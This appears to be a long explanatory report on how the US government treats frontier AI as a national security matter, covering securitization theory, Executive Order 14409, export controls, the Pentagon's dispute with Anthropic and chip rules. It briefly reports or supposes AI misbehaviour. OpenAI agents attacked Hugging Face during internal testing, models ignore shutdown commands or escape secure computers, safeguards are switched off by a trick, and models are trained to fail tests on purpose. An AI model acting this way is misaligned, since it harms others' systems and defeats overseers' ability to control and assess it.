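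Trump has tried to get people outside the government to use the term. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though Arnold & Porter note that he named no penalty. In late November he announced that the SEC would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The SEC's staff could apply softer pressure by questioning companies that keep the old term in their filings.

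A bank that had to tell its shareholders it approves mortgages with super intelligence would be informing them less accurately than it does now, though Trump says he and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, like accuracy in language.

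## What it means to treat AI as a national security issue

A government can treat a technology as a national security issue in four ways:

- Officials describe it as a threat or a strategic asset.
- Intelligence, military or other security agencies take charge of the policy.
- The government uses legal powers meant for exceptional dangers, such as blocking a sale or directing what factories produce.
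- Secrecy replaces the ordinary public process of hearings, published drafts and comments.

A government can do any of these without the others. The easiest is to describe AI as a security issue. US intelligence agencies put AI at the centre of their 2026 threat assessment and called it a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, but such an assessment doesn't bind anyone. Clayton's CNBC interview was also mostly description, since he pointed to product-liability law to deal with the harms. His appointment put an intelligence chief in the lead without giving him new powers. Britain instead gives ministers, not a security agency, the power to block the takeover of an AI company on security grounds. A government can also adopt secrecy alone, as when the White House kept the SIF's charter secret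 even though it mostly just requires a report.

### Securitization theory

In international relations scholarship, "securitization" means moving a subject out of ordinary politics and into security. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver developed the idea, and *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) turned it into a general framework. Wæver compares calling something a security problem to promising or betting, where saying the words performs the act. He explains in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that an official who says "security" claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary.

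An analyst applying the theory identifies who declares the threat, what they want to protect, which audience has to accept the claim, and what exceptional measures follow. The audience matters because, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out, the attempt fails if lawmakers or the public will not tolerate the measures.

In the American case, Trump and Clayton declare the threat and mainly want faster development in response. Many Americans already think AI is dangerous, but most people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails. Voters can therefore agree with Clayton about the danger and still reject his remedy.

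The theory cannot show whether a threat is real, since a government may securitize a minor problem or neglect a deadly one. Judging whether the security label is justified requires other evidence.

Security language also comes in milder forms. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) codes 25 American texts by officials, experts and journalists. It separates the language of threat, which names an adversary and justifies extraordinary action, from the language of risk, which looks for causes of harm and recommends precautions. In Biden's 2023 order, regulation made up about 20% of the coded material and militarization under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up about 3% and militarization 11%, and there were 696 references to China.

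The study recommends the language of risk because it fits more easily into normal law and international agreements. That reason is plausible, but the study's word counts don't test it. A national security commission would naturally write more about the military than a White House order on safety, and the study does not compare how the resulting policies worked.

Other scholars think the theory pays too much attention to speeches. Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, reviewed 83 journal articles and found a group of critics who argue that security policy often grows out of bureaucratic routine. This criticism fits the American case well, since Clayton acquired the SIF in October and the cyber director's office in November without anyone having to declare an emergency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United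 States, the EU and China, likewise finds the theory weak at explaining how governments turn a declared threat into working rules.

### What the government wants to protect

Officials who invoke national security rarely say what they want to protect. With AI, they could mean the country's lead over its rivals, its computer systems, or its people's ability to keep AI under control.

| What to protect | Main danger | Policies that fit |
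|---|---|---|
| The lead over rivals | Another country catches up | Export controls on chips, faster permits for data centres, protection against theft, light rules at home |
| Systems against attack | Anyone with a capable model, at home or abroad | Repairing software, reporting incidents, early access for defenders |
| People against loss of control | Any developer's AI, including an American one, that its operators cannot stop | Tests before internal use, limits on training, shared rules with rivals |

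Suppose an American company finds that its new model can break into most hospital networks. Officials would want the company to hold the model back for three months while engineers repaired the hospitals' software, but they would also want American firms and the military to start using it immediately to protect the country's lead over China. If the model also ignored commands to shut down, the company would have to stop running it even on its own machines, whatever China was doing.

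Clayton tends to merge these aims. He told the Wall Street Journal that being first "will better enable us to address those risks", The Korea Times reports. That may be true of some risks, but a longer lead over China would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an American company's own agents. Spies, utilities and rival countries each need a different policy, but he grouped them together in his October interview and said of the rivals "We need to stay ahead of them", according to Asianet Newsable.

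Some measures serve more than one aim. Better protection for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, keeps them from both Chinese spies and terrorists. A government that wants to stay ahead in AI can still regulate it. The Manhattan Institute's 2024 *A Playbook for AI Policy* proposed loosening rules on energy and construction, overseeing the training of the strongest models, and requiring incident reports.

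### Atomic energy and encryption

The United States has treated two earlier technologies as security matters, with very different results.

After Hiroshima, few people doubted that atomic energy was a national security issue, yet Congress transferred control of it from the army to a civilian commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the commission exceptional powers, including control over the material that fuels a bomb. The law also made all information about designing or making atomic weapons secret unless officials declassified it. This doctrine is called "born secret" because it applies from the moment someone creates the information, even if that person is a private citizen working from library books.

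In 1979 the government used the doctrine to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the courts never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

Secrecy didn't preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the wartime programme. Controls on uranium and plutonium have probably done more than secrecy about weapon design to limit the number of nuclear powers.

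Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. The State Department licensed exports on the advice of the NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could generally sell only weakened versions abroad, with keys 40 bits long. In 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in eight days using about 120 computers.

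The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting the government recover the keys. The NSA kept the chip's algorithm secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, examined a test device and found a way around the part that gave the government access.

Foreign companies sold strong encryption anyway, and online shops needed it to protect credit card numbers. Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996, and rules issued in January 2000 let companies export most retail products after a single review. Police and intelligence officials kept describing encryption as a danger after the government had given up most of its special powers over it.

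Frontier AI resembles both nuclear technology and encryption software. Training a new model takes many advanced chips, which governments can restrict roughly as they restrict uranium. But a finished model is a file, like encryption software, and export rules cannot recall it once a company has published it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars who combine the analogy of a nuclear arms race, in which one side's defences frighten the other, with that of a patent race, in which nobody knows how far away the prize is. This combination seems to fit AI better than the nuclear analogy alone, because most customers for frontier models want help with office work.

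### The argument for the security label

The argument for treating AI as a security issue has four premises, and they do not all support the same policy.

The first is the scale of the possible harm. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, calls new model releases "national security events" because the latest systems can find thousands of flaws in infrastructure that engineers thought secure. The July break-ins support his claim. But great harm is a reason for government action, not necessarily for action by security agencies. Civilian regulators oversee vaccines and airliners, which can also kill many people if they are defective. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the same point about Biden's reporting rules for large models, which resemble ordinary practice in the drug and aviation industries.

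Classified intelligence is a better reason to involve the agencies. A company cannot learn from public sources how far a secret Chinese programme has advanced, or which government was behind a theft. Some testing also requires classified information. Nuclear weapon designs are secret by law, so only people with security clearances can properly check whether a chatbot reveals them. The agencies therefore have to take part in the work, but it doesn't follow that they should lead it.

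Supporters also argue that security agencies can respond faster. Attackers can use a new flaw within hours, while Congress takes years to pass a law, and security agencies have staff on duty all night. A civilian regulator can also move quickly if it already has the legal power. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded much of the Boeing 737 MAX 9 fleet the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. The need for speed is therefore mainly a reason to pass a law granting that power before an emergency.

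The last premise is that a foreign state could steal the models. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run for free, and few companies can hold off a determined spy service alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that defending AI systems from such adversaries takes more than technical fixes, and proposes both national deterrence and security standards that auditors can check. Only a government can deter another state by threatening retaliation, but standards for locks, staff vetting and network design are ordinary regulation that a civilian agency could write with the NSA's advice.

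### Proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a much larger conclusion from similar premises in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and would then speed up its own development until it reached superintelligence. In his view, AI companies could not keep such a system from China because they had the security of ordinary start-ups, and no start-up should be in charge of one anyway. He expected the US government to have its own project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps working with the companies as the Pentagon works with its contractors. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Aschenbrenner has since founded an AI investment firm, which gives him a financial interest in the subject.

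That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The comparison with the wartime bomb programme is loose, because the army built the bomb in secret for a single customer, while a government AI project would have to take over or compete with companies that already sell to millions of people.

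Neither proposal has yet led to such a project. In March 2025 policymakers in Congress were considering the commission's idea, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme uses the Energy Department's data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research, and private companies still build the frontier models. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong.

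Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and two co-authors argued against the commission's plan. They wrote that it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", and warned that China might attack the project before it succeeded. They expected a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country would sabotage a rival's attempt at superintelligence. Experts at RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, called the theory's assumptions optimistic, because cloud computing spreads the work over many sites and spies would struggle to tell how close a rival was.

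RAND's doubts weaken the claim that such a standoff would be stable, but they don't make a Manhattan Project safer. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is to superintelligence may attack too early.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the security label worry first about secrecy. Much of what the public knows about the July attack comes from three outsiders who examined OpenAI's records and published their findings. If an intelligence agency had classified those records, the public might have only OpenAI's own account. *High vs. Low AGI* adds that security agencies can decide who takes part in a programme and control how the public hears about it.

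Defenders of secrecy usually reply that some details have to stay secret, such as a working method for attacking an unrepaired flaw, which is reasonable. They also say that cleared inspectors and the intelligence committees of Congress can check the rest, but cleared inspectors are few, and Blaze found the weakness in the Clipper chip from outside the government. Officials could keep a flaw secret until it is repaired and still publish how the company failed.

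Another objection is that talk of an AI race can itself do harm. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that such talk, like a real race, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Companies have since found such talk useful, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes their leaders promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when officials equate AI leadership with national security, they create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because any rule can then look like a threat to the country's survival.

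China's ambitions do not depend on how Americans talk about AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including Chinese plans for global leadership in AI. But a country can want to lead in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on getting there first. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

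Security language can also help countries cooperate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons for their own security and only later negotiated a treaty banning them. Whether this could happen with AI depends on what each government wants to protect. Washington and Beijing cannot both lead in AI, but both would benefit if neither lost control of its systems.

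The label may also draw attention away from civil harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that present suffering fades into "background noise" while governments prepare for hypothetical systems and leave labour protections out of date. In November, Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* called Clayton's focus on threats a fine starting place. Defenders can answer that the labour and consumer agencies keep their responsibilities whatever Clayton does, and that the SIF's charter mentions civil liberties. Both points are formally true, but a president has limited time for AI, and no one on the SIF is assigned to represent a clerk who loses her job to a chatbot. Britain's AISI also ruled out a focus on bias when it put "security" in its name.

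The most serious objection is that treating AI as a national security issue could give the president too much power. Wæver writes that power holders can always try to securitize an issue "to gain control over it", because the state decides what counts as a security problem. Judges tend to defer to the president on security, and secrecy makes his mistakes harder to find. His power would grow further if a government-run project built a superintelligence, because he would then control something that no court or Congress has ever had to restrain.

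Aschenbrenner replies that somebody will hold this power in any case, and that an elected government with courts and a constitution is a better choice than the head of a start-up. This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but it assumes that those checks would still work on a secret programme. Congress could make that more likely by setting limits before it granted the powers, including an expiry date, regular reports to its committees and a judge's approval for orders to companies. In 1946 it put atomic energy under civilian control and created a joint House and Senate committee to oversee it, even though it kept the science secret.

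## The security powers Washington has used on frontier AI

The American measures that bind AI companies mostly rest on export and military purchasing laws, because Congress has given no agency general authority over AI models. The one process designed specifically for frontier models, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary, and its detailed rules are secret.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

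In April 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gives officials up to 30 days with each frontier model, down from 90 in the version he postponed in May. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory.

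The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
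3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can start on repairs early.

The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing, clearance or permits for new models. It doesn't mention the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton has had a formal role in the process only since November, when he took temporary charge of the cyber director's office.

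Suppose a company finishes training a model in early January, and in the company's own tests the model finds serious flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. The company plans to release it to selected partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, and asks the government whether the order covers it. The company may not learn how close the decision was, because the government's tests are classified, the threshold is unpublished, and under the order the government will share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

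If the NSA's director decides that the model is covered, officials can use it from 30 January, under rules that protect the company's secrets. Meanwhile, officials and the company agree on the partners, perhaps forty water utilities and the makers of the faulty software. The partners then have all of March to make repairs. The company chooses whether to allow that month, because the order's 30-day period ends with the release to partners, although some news reports say it ends with the public release.

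If the testers discovered on 27 February that a simple trick switched off the model's safeguards, they could ask the company to wait but would have no power under the order to require it. A company that never contacted the government would break no rule. The order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking, because the tests measure only cyber capabilities. The company could also run the model on its own computers as much as it liked throughout January. OpenAI's agents were running in this kind of internal test when they attacked Hugging Face.

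The lesser-known half of the order covers defence, and it does bind federal agencies. CISA had 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian government networks. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to find software flaws and decide which to fix first. This may prove more useful than the testing. Early warning of a flaw does little for a rural hospital with nobody to install the fix.

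### What has happened under the order

The framework for voluntary access was due on 1 August. The administration probably met that deadline, but the only evidence outsiders have is its own statements. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework was finished on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an unnamed White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that no outsider knew which models it covered.

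The government has not published a list of covered models. A voluntary Commerce Department review of a new model is not an NSA designation. In the closest public example, which predates the framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, then opened it more widely about two weeks later.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but wants them to publish the threshold for review. She notes that export rules for encryption stated the permitted key length openly while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is a good one because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, while a published description of the abilities that trigger a review would reveal much less.

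The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use their say over who becomes a trusted partner against companies in conflict with the administration. No public evidence shows that they have done so, but without published criteria a rejected hospital or software company couldn't tell whether it had failed a security check or been rejected for its political ties.

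The government's civilian testing centre, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), could offset some of this, but its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

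### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Trump had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing ten days earlier. The licence requirement doesn't legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer applies only to the section that contains it and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

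According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed another American company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Commerce feared military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The requirement applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

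The department's legal argument was new. It relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Officials had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. They also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software generally wasn't one. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

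*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the Mythos requirement on 26 June and withdrew the whole requirement four days later. No court seems to have ruled on the department's reading of the law before then, so the department could try to impose such a requirement again.

The letter worked as an emergency brake, since the models were offline within about a day, but only by accident, because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. If it could have, every American would have kept access, including American criminals. The letter also changed what "voluntary" means for other companies. When OpenAI agreed to its limited release of GPT-5.6, it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best products. Conner goes a little far in calling the new framework a "de facto"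 licensing system, since a company can legally ignore the process, but it's easy to see why a company would hesitate to do so.

### Biden's memorandum and its replacement

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, in October 2024. In it, he ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster, and made the Commerce Department's testing institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for safety tests. He also ordered the NSA to build up classified testing of models' hacking abilities, so the similar part of Trump's 2026 order is not entirely new. A companion document forbade some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

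Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made the military depend on single suppliers. The new memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from several companies quickly, build secure computing centres and recruit a reserve of outside experts. The AI systems they use must be "robust, steerable, controllable".

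Both memorandums direct government agencies, not companies, but one provision of Trump's will affect companies that want to sell to the government. It requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The provision appears to be a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had begun four months earlier.

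### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then argued over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

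The supply chain risk label lets the Pentagon remove a supplier's products from its systems and bar contractors from using them in their work for the department. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations. Anthropic has won one case and lost the other.

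In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions and had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that only the company's conduct mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

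Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her position seems stronger on practical grounds. A commander needs to know that a system won't refuse an order halfway through an operation, but the Pentagon could get that certainty by buying from another company. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reasoning any of these companies could become a supply-chain risk after a failed negotiation.

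The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's decision was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The two disputes put Anthropic in an odd position. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions because they might work, while Commerce acted out of concern that they might fail. On the day Commerce relaxed its letter, Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Each decision may have been defensible, but it's hard to see a single policy behind all of them.

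### Chips and overseas data centres

Controls on AI chips are the oldest and most developed of these powers. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting the chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to provide computing power to customers in China.

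On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule restricting remote access to AI chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of about twenty other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how many calculations chips can do and how precisely. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024, counts for roughly 16,000 units. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

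That is far too few for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips or more, but plenty for a Chinese bank's customer service. If a Chinese laboratory rented 700 chips at each of twenty separate sites, it would struggle to train one large model, and if it linked the sites, they would count as one under the rule.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre in Malaysia with 5,000 American chips needs permission to start renting them to a Chinese company. Operators that already have such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient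 has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule formally ends Biden's diffusion rule, which the administration had already declined to enforce.

Commerce issued the rule, but its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The firm also doubts that Commerce has the legal power it claims, since the department used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export and had pressed Congress for a law letting it regulate remote access. Commerce now maintains that a rule from October 2023 already banned the practice, although many companies had built data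 centres on the understanding that it was allowed.

The government has, by contrast, loosened its policy on direct sales. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 Commerce began reviewing licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy 1,000 of these chips and keep them in Beijing, while a data centre in Malaysia needs permission to rent that company the same number.

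These policies are consistent if the aim is to require an American licence for every large transfer, so that officials can cap the number of chips and refuse military buyers, but less so if the aim is to stay as far ahead of China as possible. An American supplier can stop servicing or replacing chips in a Malaysian data centre, but Washington loses most of its influence over a chip once it's in Beijing.

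### The cryptography warning

The best recent test of how the system reacts to a new capability began on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack a kind of mathematical problem that protects encrypted data. The method is theoretical and would need a larger quantum computer than anyone has built. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers.

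Two days later the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement confirming that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some" cryptography now in use. The agencies didn't name which cryptography was affected, and after consulting the companies they judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They expected criminals and foreign adversaries to acquire similar AI abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The same day, the NSA separately told agencies with national security systems that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat". The NSA advised them to isolate any systems they couldn't upgrade immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

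The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Foreign intelligence services can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a better method, so a threat can be serious for secrets that must be kept for thirty years without endangering bank accounts this week.

The agencies recommended moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. However, Anthropic's discovery concerns "structured lattices", the type of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The recommendation still makes sense, because a large quantum computer would certainly break the older systems, while the new attack on lattices remains hypothetical. But agencies would be wise to choose equipment that lets them switch algorithms.

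Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and other companies backed the advice the same day. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal", in a post quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Trump had already ordered agencies in June to switch to new encryption methods by 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. The statement set no new deadline, and Arab News reports that American and British cyber officials have been aiming for 2031.

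The government reacted quickly, and the agencies had a good reason to keep the details secret while systems remained vulnerable. But the response depended on the companies choosing to disclose what they had found. The models behind Anthropic's discovery were unreleased, so the access period in Trump's June order need not have begun, and the order's tests might have missed a skill in pure mathematics. A company could have kept such a discovery secret without breaking any federal AI rule.

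### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Who leads | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, testing and early access (June 2026) | Computer systems against attack | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | No |
| Export licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (12–30 June 2026) | US systems and secrets against foreign intelligence | Commerce | Yes, but it bound only Anthropic and has ended |
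| National security memorandum (June 2026, replacing Biden's) | Military and intelligence access to reliable AI | White House | No, except through contracts |
| Supply-chain designation (from February 2026) | The Pentagon's freedom to use the AI it buys | Pentagon | Yes, Anthropic and defence contractors |
| Chip controls, with remote access since November 2026 | The American lead over China | Commerce, with the Treasury and the National Security Council | Yes, mainly chip suppliers and data centres |
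| Cryptography statement and NSA advice (December 2026) | Encrypted data | Cyber director's office, NSA and CISA | No |

Washington has backed its description of AI as a security issue with exceptional legal powers and considerable secrecy. No single agency leads, and Clayton leads only where he is standing in as cyber director. The government has mostly imposed requirements on companies under existing laws on foreign trade or its own purchases. It has no comparable law for a dangerous model that an American company releases to Americans, so this pattern doesn't show that officials care more about China than about hacked hospitals.

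### Powers that remain unused

Washington has not imposed general licensing on frontier models, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims it. The closest step was the June letter to Anthropic, which covered only foreign users of that company's models. A licensing system for domestic releases would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

The Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, also lets the president put government orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, according to press reports, but chose the supply-chain designation instead. Forcing a company to retrain a model without its safeguards would go much further than making it deliver an existing product faster, which is an ordinary use of the law. The courts would probably have to decide whether the law allows it.

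There is no public record of officials classifying a commercial model's weights. The government can generally classify information only if it owns, produced or controls it, which excludes most of what a private company trains for its own customers. The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons is an exception, but no similar law exists for AI. Officials could classify a model that a company built for them under a secret contract, and the public might never hear of it. Biden's diffusion rule would have put export controls on the weights of some advanced models, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records, but the government never enforced it.

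Government ownership of a frontier AI developer has become more plausible since Washington took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, though it doesn't appear to own part of any leading developer. Buying shares from a willing company is legally much easier than seizing one; the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. But a minority stake might make the government a worse regulator, because strict rules would lower the value of its shares.

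### Loss of control

None of these measures is aimed at an AI system that its developer cannot stop. The June memorandum comes closest because it requires controllable systems, but it covers only those that the military and the intelligence agencies use. The tests under Executive Order 14409 might catch some dangerous models indirectly, since a model needs hacking skills to break out of a secure computer. But the tests measure only a model's abilities, not whether it would use them against instructions.

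The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, work that the Justice Department's new task force now coordinates. Prosecution suits cases where someone deliberately uses AI to commit a crime, but it fits the Hugging Face case poorly. The main federal hacking law generally requires somebody to have gained access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to attack another company.

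In the voluntary Accord, the companies agreed at the meeting on 3 December to announce by the end of the month how they would stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways", CNA reports. The government has no legal power to check their internal tests. Outside investigators could examine OpenAI's records in August only because the company gave them access.

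## The case for being first

The primacy argument holds that a country is safer if it reaches the most advanced AI before its rivals. When he became AI czar, Jay Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high," and added that coming second increases risks "particularly from our adversaries", as The Korea Times reports. Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He also argues that strict oversight would weaken American companies against Chinese ones, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

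None of these statements is a complete argument. To conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can, one also has to believe that:

- rivals will build advanced AI whatever the United States does;
- the first country to have it gains a large or lasting advantage;
- China would not slow down if the United States did;
- the leader can manage the risks of AI better than a follower could;
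- going faster adds less danger than being in the lead removes.

A person who rejects the last of these can still want the United States to stay ahead, for instance by guarding its models against theft, but can't support moving fast regardless of the consequences.

### What rivals are building

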